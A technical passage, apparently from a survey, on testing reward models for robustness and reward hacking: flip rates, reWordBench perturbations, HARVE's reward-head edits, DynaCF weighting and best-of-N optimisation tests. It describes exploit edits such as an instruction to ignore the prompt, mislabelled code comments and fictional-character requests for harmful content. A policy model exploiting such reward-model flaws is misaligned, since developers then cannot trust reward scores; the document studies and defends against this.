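Accuracy on held-out pairs measures how often a reward model makes errors but gives little information about why, because the two responses in a pair usually differ in many ways. A researcher can isolate a cause by making one change to a pair and comparing the scores before and after. This method suits boosting, in which each new component is meant to correct particular errors, because the researcher can reproduce one of those errors and check whether the component has removed it.

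### Invariance tests and exploit tests

An invariance test changes the input in a way that doesn't affect which response is better, such as paraphrasing, changing the layout or adding typing errors to both responses. The reward model should rank the pair as it did before, although both scores may fall if the change makes the responses harder to read.

An exploit test damages a good answer or adds something appealing but irrelevant. If a legal answer loses a necessary step but keeps its confident tone, its score should fall. Adding a sentence that calls the answer helpful and safe should not raise the score.

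A reward model has to pass both kinds of test. A model that scored every response zero would pass every invariance test because its rankings would never change, but it would never mark down a damaged answer.

### Flip rate and drop in accuracy

The flip rate is the share of pairs whose ranking changes after the edit. If a pairs go from right to wrong and b pairs go from wrong to right, out of n pairs in total, then

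flip rate = (a + b)/n and drop in accuracy = (a − b)/n.

Suppose a researcher changes the layout of 1,000 pairs, with these results:

| | Right after the change | Wrong after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 680 | 120 |
| Wrong before | 120 | 80 |

Accuracy is 80% both before and after the layout change, but the ranking changed in 240 pairs, a flip rate of 24%. Someone who looked only at average accuracy would wrongly conclude that layout has no effect on this reward model.

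Accuracy limits the flip rate but doesn't determine it. If accuracy is p before the change and q after it, and both are above 50%, the flip rate lies between |p − q| and (1 − p) + (1 − q). With 80% accuracy both times, the flip rate could be anything from 0% to 40%.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* uses a stricter standard, under which a reward model is unstable on a pair if at least one meaning-preserving change turns a correct ranking into a wrong one. A test with only a few changes therefore finds only some of the unstable pairs.

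A high flip rate can also be desirable. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) studies reward models that adapt to preference examples in their input. In one experiment, the researchers reversed those examples so that the better of two unchanged responses became the worse one. The model should then change its ranking, so a higher flip rate means better performance.

### Small edits to benchmark pairs

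*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 changes to pairs from RewardBench and tested ten leading reward models. Seven output scores, and three are language models that choose between two responses. Some changes follow fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks. Others imitate natural variation, such as paraphrases, typing errors and speech-recognition mistakes. The rest target code, mathematics or safety.

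The table shows how far accuracy fell for the least and most affected models. A negative drop is a gain.

| Change | Range of drops, in points | Accuracy of the most affected model |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one word from the prompt and each response | −1 to 4 | 90% → 86% |
| Swap the answer formats in maths pairs | −1 to 23 | 95% → 73% |
| Put the chosen response above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 3 to 43 | 87% → 44% |
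| Shift each letter of the prompt by two places | 7 to 73 | 92% → 19% |
| Append the other response's code where it will never run | 17 to 78 | 93% → 15% |
| Ask for harmful content through a fictional character | −8 to 82 | 91% → 8% |
| Label each line of correct code "bad" and each line of wrong code "good" | 35 to 86 | 96% → 10% |

The code comments don't affect what the program does, but they reversed most rankings for some models. The letter shift is a less convincing test of robustness, because a reward model may be unable to decode the prompt. Ordinary paraphrases also lowered one Skywork model's accuracy from 91% to 75%.

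The maths result reveals a flaw in RewardBench. Every correct solution has its final answer in a box, and every wrong one has it under an "Answer" heading. A reward model can therefore rank these pairs correctly by format alone. If a developer boosted on such data, a component that detects boxes would have an edge of 1 without learning any mathematics.

Wu and colleagues report drops in accuracy, which can hide flips. Appending phrases such as "and true is true" to the prompt and responses raised the accuracy of one model, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, from 71% to 83%, so its flip rate was between 12% and 46%. Of the seven models that output scores, the one that ranked the original pairs best lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

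### Training for consistent scores

To make scores more stable, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on responses with human quality scores and on paraphrases of those responses. For a response y with human score s and a paraphrase ỹ, the loss is

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))².

The second term penalises the model for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. The experiments use α = 10. The table compares this model with one trained in the ordinary way and averages the results over the changes in reWordBench.

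| RewardBench section | Training | Original pairs | Changed pairs | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | ordinary | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 |
| Chat | consistent | 90.5% | 82.6% | 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | ordinary | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 |
| Chat Hard | consistent | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 |
| Safety | ordinary | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 |
| Safety | consistent | 78.9% | 73.1% | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | ordinary | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 |
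| Reasoning | consistent | 84.9% | 69.1% | 15.8 |

The drop in accuracy from the original pairs to the changed ones shrank in all four sections, partly because accuracy on the original pairs fell. In Chat Hard, accuracy fell by 4.2 points on the original pairs and rose by 3.6 on the changed ones. In Safety, accuracy fell on both, so the smaller drop there is not an improvement. Adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples also reduced the drops, but by less.

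The training transferred to changes not used in training. In Chat Hard, the average drop under changes other than paraphrase shrank from 17.1 to 8.9 points. The drop under paraphrase barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4.

A boosted component would need a different target, because the earlier components stay frozen. If a paraphrase lowers the frozen sum's score from 2.0 to 1.4, a new component that scores both versions the same leaves the 0.6-point gap. To close the gap, the component's output, multiplied by the step size, has to be 0.6 higher on the paraphrase than on the original. This requires features that capture whatever made the frozen score fall, which may be difficult for paraphrases because the Residual Correction Head often failed to correct them.

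### Attractive answers that are worse

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo et al., 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a test with 1,203 pairs of "gold" and "hacked" answers covering 13 exploit patterns. For 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, GPT-5-mini rewrote a gold answer to introduce one fault while keeping its length and structure. Two attorneys had written or revised the gold answers, and three law students checked the pairs. The hacked answers are on average only 1% longer, so a preference for length can't explain the results. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, an existing test of instruction following, and mostly compare separately written answers.

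The table shows how often eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters scored the gold answer higher, for six of the patterns.

| Fault in the hacked answer | Lowest model | Highest model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes caveats such as "generally" | 21% | 77% | 60% |
| Omits part of a legal test | 46% | 79% | 62% |
| Answers a similar but different prompt | 45% | 90% | 67% |
| Cites invented cases or statutes | 34% | 98% | 77% |
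| Bends the reasoning towards the user's preferred outcome | 51% | 99% | 84% |
| Reverses the burden of proof | 87% | 100% | 97% |

Across all 13 patterns, the models' averages ranged from 68% to 84%, and larger models were not reliably safer. The individual figures are imprecise because each legal pattern has at most 70 test pairs. At 60% accuracy, the standard error is about 6 points.

Other evidence confirms that reward models undervalue caution. *One Bias After Another*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested five reward models on answers that began with an expression of doubt, such as "I'm not entirely sure". When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones.

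A reward model should score a wrong answer higher if it is hedged, but it shouldn't score a correct answer higher if it is hedged. A boosted component that gives every hedged answer the same bonus can't do both.

To test for length bias, the researchers used school mathematics questions, each with a short correct answer (171 words on average), a long correct answer (477 words) and an incorrect answer (184 words). A reward model without length bias would rank each correct answer above the incorrect one equally often. An older model based on DeBERTa favoured the long correct answer. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove length bias, ranked the correct answer below the incorrect one more often when the correct answer was long. Yet for one of these newer models, length and reward had a correlation of 0.27 on RewardBench 2. A correlation across different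 answers can therefore hide how a reward model treats extra words in the same answer.

Reward models changed their judgments most clearly when the user gave an opinion. *One Bias After Another* tested this only on questions where a reward model had given the correct answer the highest score. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models agreed with it in 24% to 63% of cases. When the user suggested the right answer, the DeBERTa model agreed with it only 60% of the time. The study also found that an answer's position in a list affected its score, and that rewards correlated weakly with how closely a response resembled the style of particular language models.

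### Editing the reward head

HARVE is a method for removing such errors without retraining. For each reward model, Liu and colleagues chose the three or four legal patterns with the worst results on a small training set. They took the pairs in which the hacked answer scored higher and averaged the difference between the two answers' final internal states. This gave one direction per pattern in the space of features. HARVE then removes those directions from the reward head w:

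w_new = w − αPw,

where P projects a vector onto the space spanned by the directions, and α sets the strength of the edit. For an internal state z, the new reward is

r_new = w · z − α(Pw) · z.

The edit is therefore equivalent to adding one linear component that HARVE estimates from misranked pairs, so it resembles a single round of boosting. Because the component is linear in the same features as the existing head, the two merge into one linear head, and the improvement must come from the new pairs.

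The table below shows how often the reward models preferred the gold answer, averaging the paper's results over all eight models. The last column covers the hard pairs in RM-Bench. The fine-tuned models were trained on 157 hacked pairs mixed with 785 ordinary ones.

| Method | Targeted patterns | Other patterns | RM-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 62.3% | 79.9% | 56.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6% | 82.1% | 57.0% |
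| HARVE | 86.2% | 80.9% | 61.7% |

HARVE gained 24.0 points on the targeted patterns (the paper's own summary gives 21.1) but only 1.0 on the others. It lowered accuracy on the other patterns for three of the eight models, and fine-tuning did better on those patterns on average. The RM-Bench gain is harder to interpret because half of it comes from one model, RM-Mistral-7B, and Liu and colleagues considered RM-Bench results when they chose α.

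The chosen values of α range from 1.10 to 2.50. At α = 1, the targeted directions have no effect on the reward. Above 1, the reward head penalises what it used to reward, and at 2.50 the penalty is one and a half times as strong as the original reward. Penalising a pattern can help if it is always bad, but it risks the kind of overcorrection seen with length.

*One Bias After Another* removes directions from the internal state instead of the head, which has the same effect on the score when the head is linear. It finds them by comparing matched answers, such as the hedged and direct versions. This reduced length, hedging and position biases, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2, originally 70.1%, stayed between 69.3% and 70.1%. The strength of the removal mattered here too. For one model, the correlation between an answer's correctness and the confidence level the model favoured rose from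 0.18 to 0.39 when the researchers fully removed the relevant directions, but fell to 0.01 when they removed 1.5 times as much.

The same approach failed on agreement with users. Any edit that reduced agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced useful agreement or had other drawbacks. The linear signals for helpful and harmful agreement overlap, so boosting would probably need non-linear components or new features to correct this error.

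### Giving less weight to unstable pairs

Changed inputs can also guide training. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, create changed versions of each chosen response with simple rules that alter formatting, wordiness or tone. Let m be the original margin and m′ the margin after a change. For a pair with one changed version, the sensitivity and the training weight are

s = |m − m′| + μ · (1 if m′ < 0, otherwise 0)
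weight = max(0.1, 1 − s),

where μ is the size of the extra penalty for a negative margin. With several changed versions, DynaCF averages both terms. The weight multiplies the pair's ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and the changed responses serve only to measure sensitivity.

Boosting often does the opposite. The table compares an unstable pair with a stable one, using μ = 0.2. The last column is the product of the residual and DynaCF's weight, which determines how strongly the pair affects training.

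| Pair | Margin | Margin after change | Residual | DynaCF weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.43 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Stable | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.12 | 0.9 | 0.11 |

Ordinary boosting gives the unstable pair 3.6 times as much weight as the stable one, while DynaCF gives the stable pair more weight. This helps if the unstable pair mainly teaches the reward model to use formatting, but it wastes information if the unstable pair is hard and its responses really differ in quality.

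DynaCF also applies the extra penalty to pairs that were already in the wrong order. For example, a pair with a margin of −1 both before and after the change loses weight even though its ranking is stable. These pairs include the errors that are most important for boosting to correct.

DynaCF raised the accuracy of reward models trained on HelpSteer3. On the hard pairs in RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 49.8% to 54.4% with an 8-billion-parameter one. On RewardBench 2, the smaller model gained 2.6 points and the larger one 0.1. The smaller model's overall RM-Bench accuracy rose from 69.0% to 73.1% with DynaCF, but dropped below the 69.0% baseline, to 66.4%, when Liu and colleagues measured sensitivity only once, before training. A developer who combined this weighting with boosting should therefore measure sensitivity again in each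 round. The developer should also divide the margins by the spread of scores, because a round that only doubled every margin would also double the measured shift.

### How a reward model can pass and still fail

Researchers choose the changes before the test, whereas a policy learns whichever wording scores best. Suppose ten paraphrases of an answer are equally good, but their scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest will on average be about 0.46 above the mean. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, that difference multiplies the odds of the top paraphrase over an average-scoring one by about 100. A test with one random paraphrase would usually miss the top one. Searches such as REFORM and Adv-RM are harder to pass because they look for changes that exploit the current reward model.

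The changes may also alter quality. One paraphrase in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* begins a reply about drinking to relieve stress with "Wow", where the original was more tactful. The paper also appends false warnings to correct answers, and some annotators might reasonably mark those answers down. If a change reverses which response is better in 5% of pairs, a perfect reward model would have a flip rate of 5%, and training towards zero would teach it errors. Researchers can estimate this share by asking annotators to compare a sample of the changed responses without seeing the originals.

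A stable ranking can also be wrong. In the layout example above, 80 pairs stayed in the wrong order. If a reward model always favours padding, paraphrases that preserve the padding will cause few flips. Researchers should therefore report accuracy on changed pairs alongside the flip rate.

Finally, a component can learn the specific changes used in the test, so its gains may not extend to other changes. HARVE gained 24.0 points on the patterns it targeted but only 1.0 on the others. Consistency training transferred better, perhaps because it penalised any difference in score between a response and its paraphrase, whereas HARVE removed only a few directions.

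### Withholding whole families of changes

A test of boosting should keep some kinds of change out of training altogether. Random splitting isn't enough, because a component that has seen letters replaced at random may easily handle letters replaced by their neighbours on the keyboard. Changes that work in similar ways should stay together in one family:

| Family | Examples | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
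| Wording | paraphrase, translation into Spanish and back | same ranking |
| Spelling | typing errors, look-alike characters | same ranking |
| Layout | quotation marks, answer format | same ranking |
| Length | padding, removal of necessary detail | padding earns nothing, lost detail lowers the score |
| False authority | invented sources, empty legal jargon | score does not rise |
| User's opinion | a wrong suggestion in the prompt | same ranking |

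The length family contains changes in both directions, so it can reveal overcorrection. The test would proceed as follows:

1. Divide the prompts into training, stopping and test sets. Keep every version of a pair in the same set.
2. Withhold one family for the final test and another for choosing the stopping round.
3. Train the boosted components on unchanged pairs and on changed pairs from the other four families.
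4. After each round, measure flip rate and accuracy on the stopping family, along with accuracy on unchanged pairs.
5. Fix the number of rounds, then measure the result on the withheld test family.
6. Repeat with a different family withheld until each has served as the final test.

The withheld family must also stay out of any search that generates training pairs and out of the choice of features. Otherwise a developer might add a feature for invented sources after seeing the model fail on them.

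The controls proposed for unfamiliar data also apply here, and every method should receive the same changed pairs. Training a second boosted model only on unchanged pairs would show how much of the improvement depends on the changed pairs.

Each family needs a separate result, since fewer flips for spelling could otherwise hide a growing tendency to reward agreement with a mistaken user.

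## Whether better test scores mean less reward hacking

A reward model can become more accurate on tests and remain just as easy to exploit. Accuracy tests use ordinary responses, sometimes with a known edit, whereas optimisation selects the highest-scoring responses. Errors among those few responses can ruin the result even if such errors are very rare in a test set.

### One bad response in a thousand

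Suppose one in 1,000 of a language model's responses is bad, but the reward model scores these bad responses above all the good ones. Best-of-N selects a bad response whenever the N candidates include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^N.

To see the effect on quality, let the gold reward of ordinary responses follow a standard normal distribution and let every bad response have a gold reward of −3. The reward model ranks the ordinary responses perfectly. The last column shows what it would achieve if it also ranked the bad responses last.

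| N | Chance of selecting a bad response | Average gold reward | Average without the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.69 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.01 | 2.34 |
| 256 | 22.6% | 1.51 | 2.83 |
| 1,024 | 64.1% | −0.76 | 3.25 |

At N = 1,024, the response the reward model selects is on average worse than one drawn at random. Yet this reward model ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly, because only 0.2% of them contain a bad response. Correcting the error would raise accuracy by just 0.2 percentage points. A test set of 1,000 random pairs would contain about two bad responses on average, with a 14% chance of containing none.

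A boosting round could therefore raise a less perfect reward model's accuracy from 75% to 77% by correcting ordinary pairs and still leave a 64% chance of selecting a bad response at N = 1,024.

### How accuracy relates to results after training

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared test scores with the results of both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished questions from real users. It covers factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. In every category except the last, the reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

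RewardBench 2 tested 113 reward models with best-of-N sampling. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, wrote 16 candidate answers to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. The average result across these benchmarks correlated with the RewardBench 2 score at 0.87. This is strong evidence that accuracy matters under mild optimisation. At N = 16, however, the rare error in the example above would affect only 1.6% of selections.

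Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before this training. The table groups the reward models by how they relate to this policy.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, with matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
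| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, with different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

Very poor reward models produced poor policies. But among the nine in the first row, RewardBench 2 scores differed by almost 19 points with no visible effect on the policies after PPO. The correlation within this group is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. The reward model that produced the best policy had the second-lowest RewardBench 2 score of the nine. Even for best-of-16, the correlation drops from 0.72 to 0.35 when the weakest of the nine is removed, so much of the benchmark's predictive power comes from separating bad reward models from decent ones. If boosting raises a decent starting scorer by a few points, that gain falls in the range where the benchmark is least predictive.

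The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest test scores and best-of-16 results, but they barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues found a similar mismatch for four other tests of reward models. Adding boosted components doesn't change the base model of the starting scorer F₀, so this mismatch would not distort a comparison between F₀ and the boosted sum. It could distort a comparison with a larger reward model built on a different base model.

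These PPO scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so two reward models could have the same score in the table even if one policy collapsed soon afterwards and the other did not. An earlier paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), reported that top reward models' scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with results after RLHF.

### Accurate rankings with small differences

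The relationship is weak partly because accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, which is the variance of a reward model's scores for one policy's responses to the same prompt.

Consider a policy with a separate adjustable logit for each response. Without a KL penalty, training changes the logit of response y at the rate

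π(y) · (r(y) − average reward).

If three equally likely responses have rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, the best one's logit rises at a rate of 0.167. With rewards of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, the ranking is the same but the rate is 0.0033, one-fiftieth as large.

Multiplying every reward by 50 would remove this difference, in line with the earlier argument about reward scale. Razin and colleagues therefore put all their reward models on a common scale. A reward model can still have low variance on that scale if it clearly separates responses the policy rarely writes but barely separates the likely ones.

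They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance at the start. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time. The result holds for both gold and learned reward, however accurate the reward model is.

To test the theory, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on prompts from UltraFeedback, with ArmoRM as the gold model. Five of the reward models learned from different mixtures of the policy's own responses and existing UltraFeedback responses. A sixth ranked responses exactly as the gold model did, but with smaller differences between their scores.

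| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's responses for all prompts | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| For half the prompts | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| For none | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with compressed scores raised gold reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model worked better than training on the gold reward itself. After one epoch, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

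These correlations come from six reward models, one of which the researchers built to separate accuracy from variance. They don't show that accuracy is harmful. Over longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner with the learned reward models and could then fall. Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but less accurate on the policy's own responses tended to cause reward hacking. Policies trained with more accurate reward models generally reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence.

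In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies against four publicly available reward models. Which reward model raised gold reward the most depended on the policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest increases in learned reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce matching increases in gold reward.

After each boosting round, a developer could rescale the reward model's scores and measure their variance across the policy's responses. If the variance rises, the new component may be better at distinguishing good answers from bad ones, or it may have started to overrate a few answers.

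### Errors that do no harm

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule for how logits change and goes further, showing that some errors speed up learning.

Suppose a policy produces an excellent response with probability 0.01, a mediocre one with probability 0.2 and bad ones the rest of the time. The gold rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, so the average reward is −0.62. Training on the gold reward raises the excellent response's logit at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 and the mediocre one's at 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284. The policy shifts towards the mediocre response, and once it produces little else, it learns very slowly.

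Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a score of −1. The average drops to −0.98, the excellent response's logit rises at a rate of 0.020, and the mediocre one's falls slightly. The policy moves directly towards the excellent response. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the excellent response is rare enough at the start. An accuracy test would still count the low score as an error whenever it compared the mediocre response with a bad one.

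In their theory, some errors also have little effect in either direction. Underrating a response usually does no harm if its score is below the policy's average and it isn't one of the best responses. Errors on very improbable responses also barely affect policy-gradient training, because a response's effect on the update is proportional to its probability.

This qualifies the example of one bad response in 1,000. Best-of-N selects such a response as soon as it appears among the candidates, but a short reinforcement learning run may barely make it more likely. This protection is temporary, because the theorem guarantees a small effect only for responses below a certain probability, and that threshold shrinks exponentially with training time. The proofs also assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a much simpler policy than a language model.

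Shang and colleagues used the theory to define a "harm-aware" accuracy, which does not count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected response scores below the policy's average reward. They trained four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters against 13 reward models each, with three runs per combination and ArmoRM as the gold model. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to pairs with improbable responses did not consistently help, so errors on such responses were probably not the main reason for the weak correlations.

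Boosting weights errors without considering whether they affect the policy. If the reward model misranks two poor answers by 3 points, the pair has a residual of 0.95, even if both answers score too low for the policy to move towards either. A developer could give these pairs less weight, but which errors are harmless depends on the policy, so the resulting reward model might suit another policy less well.

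Razin et al. and Shang et al. mainly measure how much gold reward rises during fairly short training. Resistance to reward hacking also depends on what happens later in training, when an error that sped up early learning could still become exploitable.

### Optimising against each reward model

The direct test is to optimise against each reward model and measure the result, as Gao and colleagues did with their gold model. For a boosted model, the test could go as follows:

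1. Choose a starting policy, a set of new prompts and a gold scorer whose training data don't overlap with the reward models' data.
2. For best-of-N, generate one large pool of candidates per prompt and score it with every reward model and the gold scorer. Results for every N can then come from the same pool.
3. For reinforcement learning, train several policies with different seeds against each reward model. Tune the KL coefficient separately for each method and save checkpoints throughout.
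4. Plot gold reward against N or KL divergence.
5. Compare the highest gold reward, the point at which it occurs, and the gold reward at the end.

The peak shows what a developer could achieve by stopping at the right time, though without gold labels the developer may not know when that is. The final value shows how much worse the result is if the developer continues too long. A boosted model might have the same peak as F₀ but a much smaller decline, which would make it safer to use without making the best policy any better.

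Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, report both values. They tested a penalty for unfamiliar responses in best-of-N. A small network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal state, T(x, y), on typical responses from the language model. Its prediction P(x, y) tends to be worse on unusual responses, so the corrected score is

r(x, y) − λ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated up to 512 candidate answers per question, and the gold reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The small network was trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

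| Questions | Score used for selection | Peak | At N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K | reward model with penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| GSM8K | penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | reward model | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| MATH-500 | reward model with penalty | 12.3 | 10.1 |
| MATH-500 | penalty alone | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | reward model | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| BigBench-Hard | reward model with penalty | 18.5 | 11.0 |
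| BigBench-Hard | penalty alone | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty raises peak accuracy by 3.3 points and accuracy at N = 512 by 9.6 points. The paper reports a 15.5% improvement over the reward model's final accuracy, but this compares the corrected score's peak with the uncorrected score's final value. It also describes accuracy as rising steadily with N, although the table shows a 1.5-point drop from the peak.

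In one example, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000. The answer was long and methodical, but it mixed up two people in the question and left out the required final line. With the penalty, the answer dropped to 996th. Some of the apparent reward hacking may therefore come from answers in the wrong format.

On the other two sets of questions, the penalty did better without the reward model. A smaller decline is weak evidence for a correction if ignoring the learned reward works even better. A test of boosting should therefore include a baseline without that reward, such as the unmodified starting policy.

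Researchers should also measure gold reward at many values of N. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem that the expected gold reward under best-of-N has at most one turning point, but this does not hold in every case. Suppose the reward model gives its highest score to an excellent response that occurs once in a million, and its next-highest to a bad response that occurs once in 1,000. As N increases, gold reward first rises, then falls as the bad response takes over, and rises again once the excellent response is likely to appear. The paper's method for finding the best N relies on a single turning point, so it could stop at the wrong one.

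### What a test under optimisation can miss

The gold model may have the same flaws as the reward model. If both overrate padded answers, gold reward can keep rising while the answers get worse. The risk is greater when the gold model also labels the training pairs, because the boosted reward model may then learn the gold model's quirks and appear more accurate as a result. Scoring against known correct answers avoids this problem in mathematics, but few open-ended tasks have an equivalent. Having people compare responses from the peak and the end of training would help check for it.

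Simulated labels are also cleaner than human ones, because labels based on a gold model's scores never contradict each other. Boosting is sensitive to wrong labels, so a simulation without label errors is likely to make it look better than it would with human labels. Flipping some labels at random would add errors, but it wouldn't reproduce the biases that annotators share.

The choice of policy can change which reward model performs best, as it did in Razin and colleagues' experiment with public reward models. Results also vary with the random seed. If final scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two methods with three runs each has a standard error of 0.41. The nine reward models in the first group of the RewardBench 2 experiment produced policies within 1.2 points of each other, so chance could explain many of the differences between them.

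A stronger optimiser may also find errors that the test missed. If a flaw occurs once in 100,000 responses, best-of-512 selects it at most 0.5% of the time. But if that flaw is worth one extra point, the earlier calculation implies that an optimal policy would show it in 18% of its responses. A good result therefore applies only up to the N or KL divergence the researchers tested. An adversarial policy like Adv-RM's would be a harder test.

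### What static tests can still do

A static test scores a fixed set of responses, so it takes far less compute than training a policy. Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 takes about 8 minutes for a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters, while ordinary RLHF took 224 GPU hours in Bukharin and colleagues' experiments. A developer can therefore run a static test after every boosting round, and because the responses stay the same, any change in accuracy comes from the new component.

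Static tests can also show where a reward model is weak. Malik and colleagues trained two reward models on the same Tulu base with different preference data. The models had similar average scores, 63.5 and 66.7, but the first scored 74.3 on factuality and 71.3 on staying on topic, while the second scored 62.9 and 93.7. A gold reward curve might show that a policy trained on the second reward model had got worse, but not that factuality was a likely cause.

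Static tests can help screen out bad reward models. A developer who saw the low scores of the reward models with reversed labels would have had reason not to use them, and the worst of these models reduced the policy's benchmark average from 54.1 to 38.0. A good score, however, does not show that a reward model will resist hacking. When Baldo and colleagues retrained their counselling reward model on the faults they had found, its test accuracy rose very slightly, but the next policy still hacked it.

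A developer can make a static test more relevant to reward hacking by including the responses that the reward model scores highest. For each of 50 prompts, the starting policy could write 1,024 responses, and annotators could compare the highest-scoring one with another chosen at random. In the example of one bad response in 1,000, the highest-scoring response would be bad for about 32 of the 50 prompts, whereas 1,000 random pairs would contain only about two bad responses. Each boosting round can change which responses score highest, though, so the annotators would have to make new comparisons.
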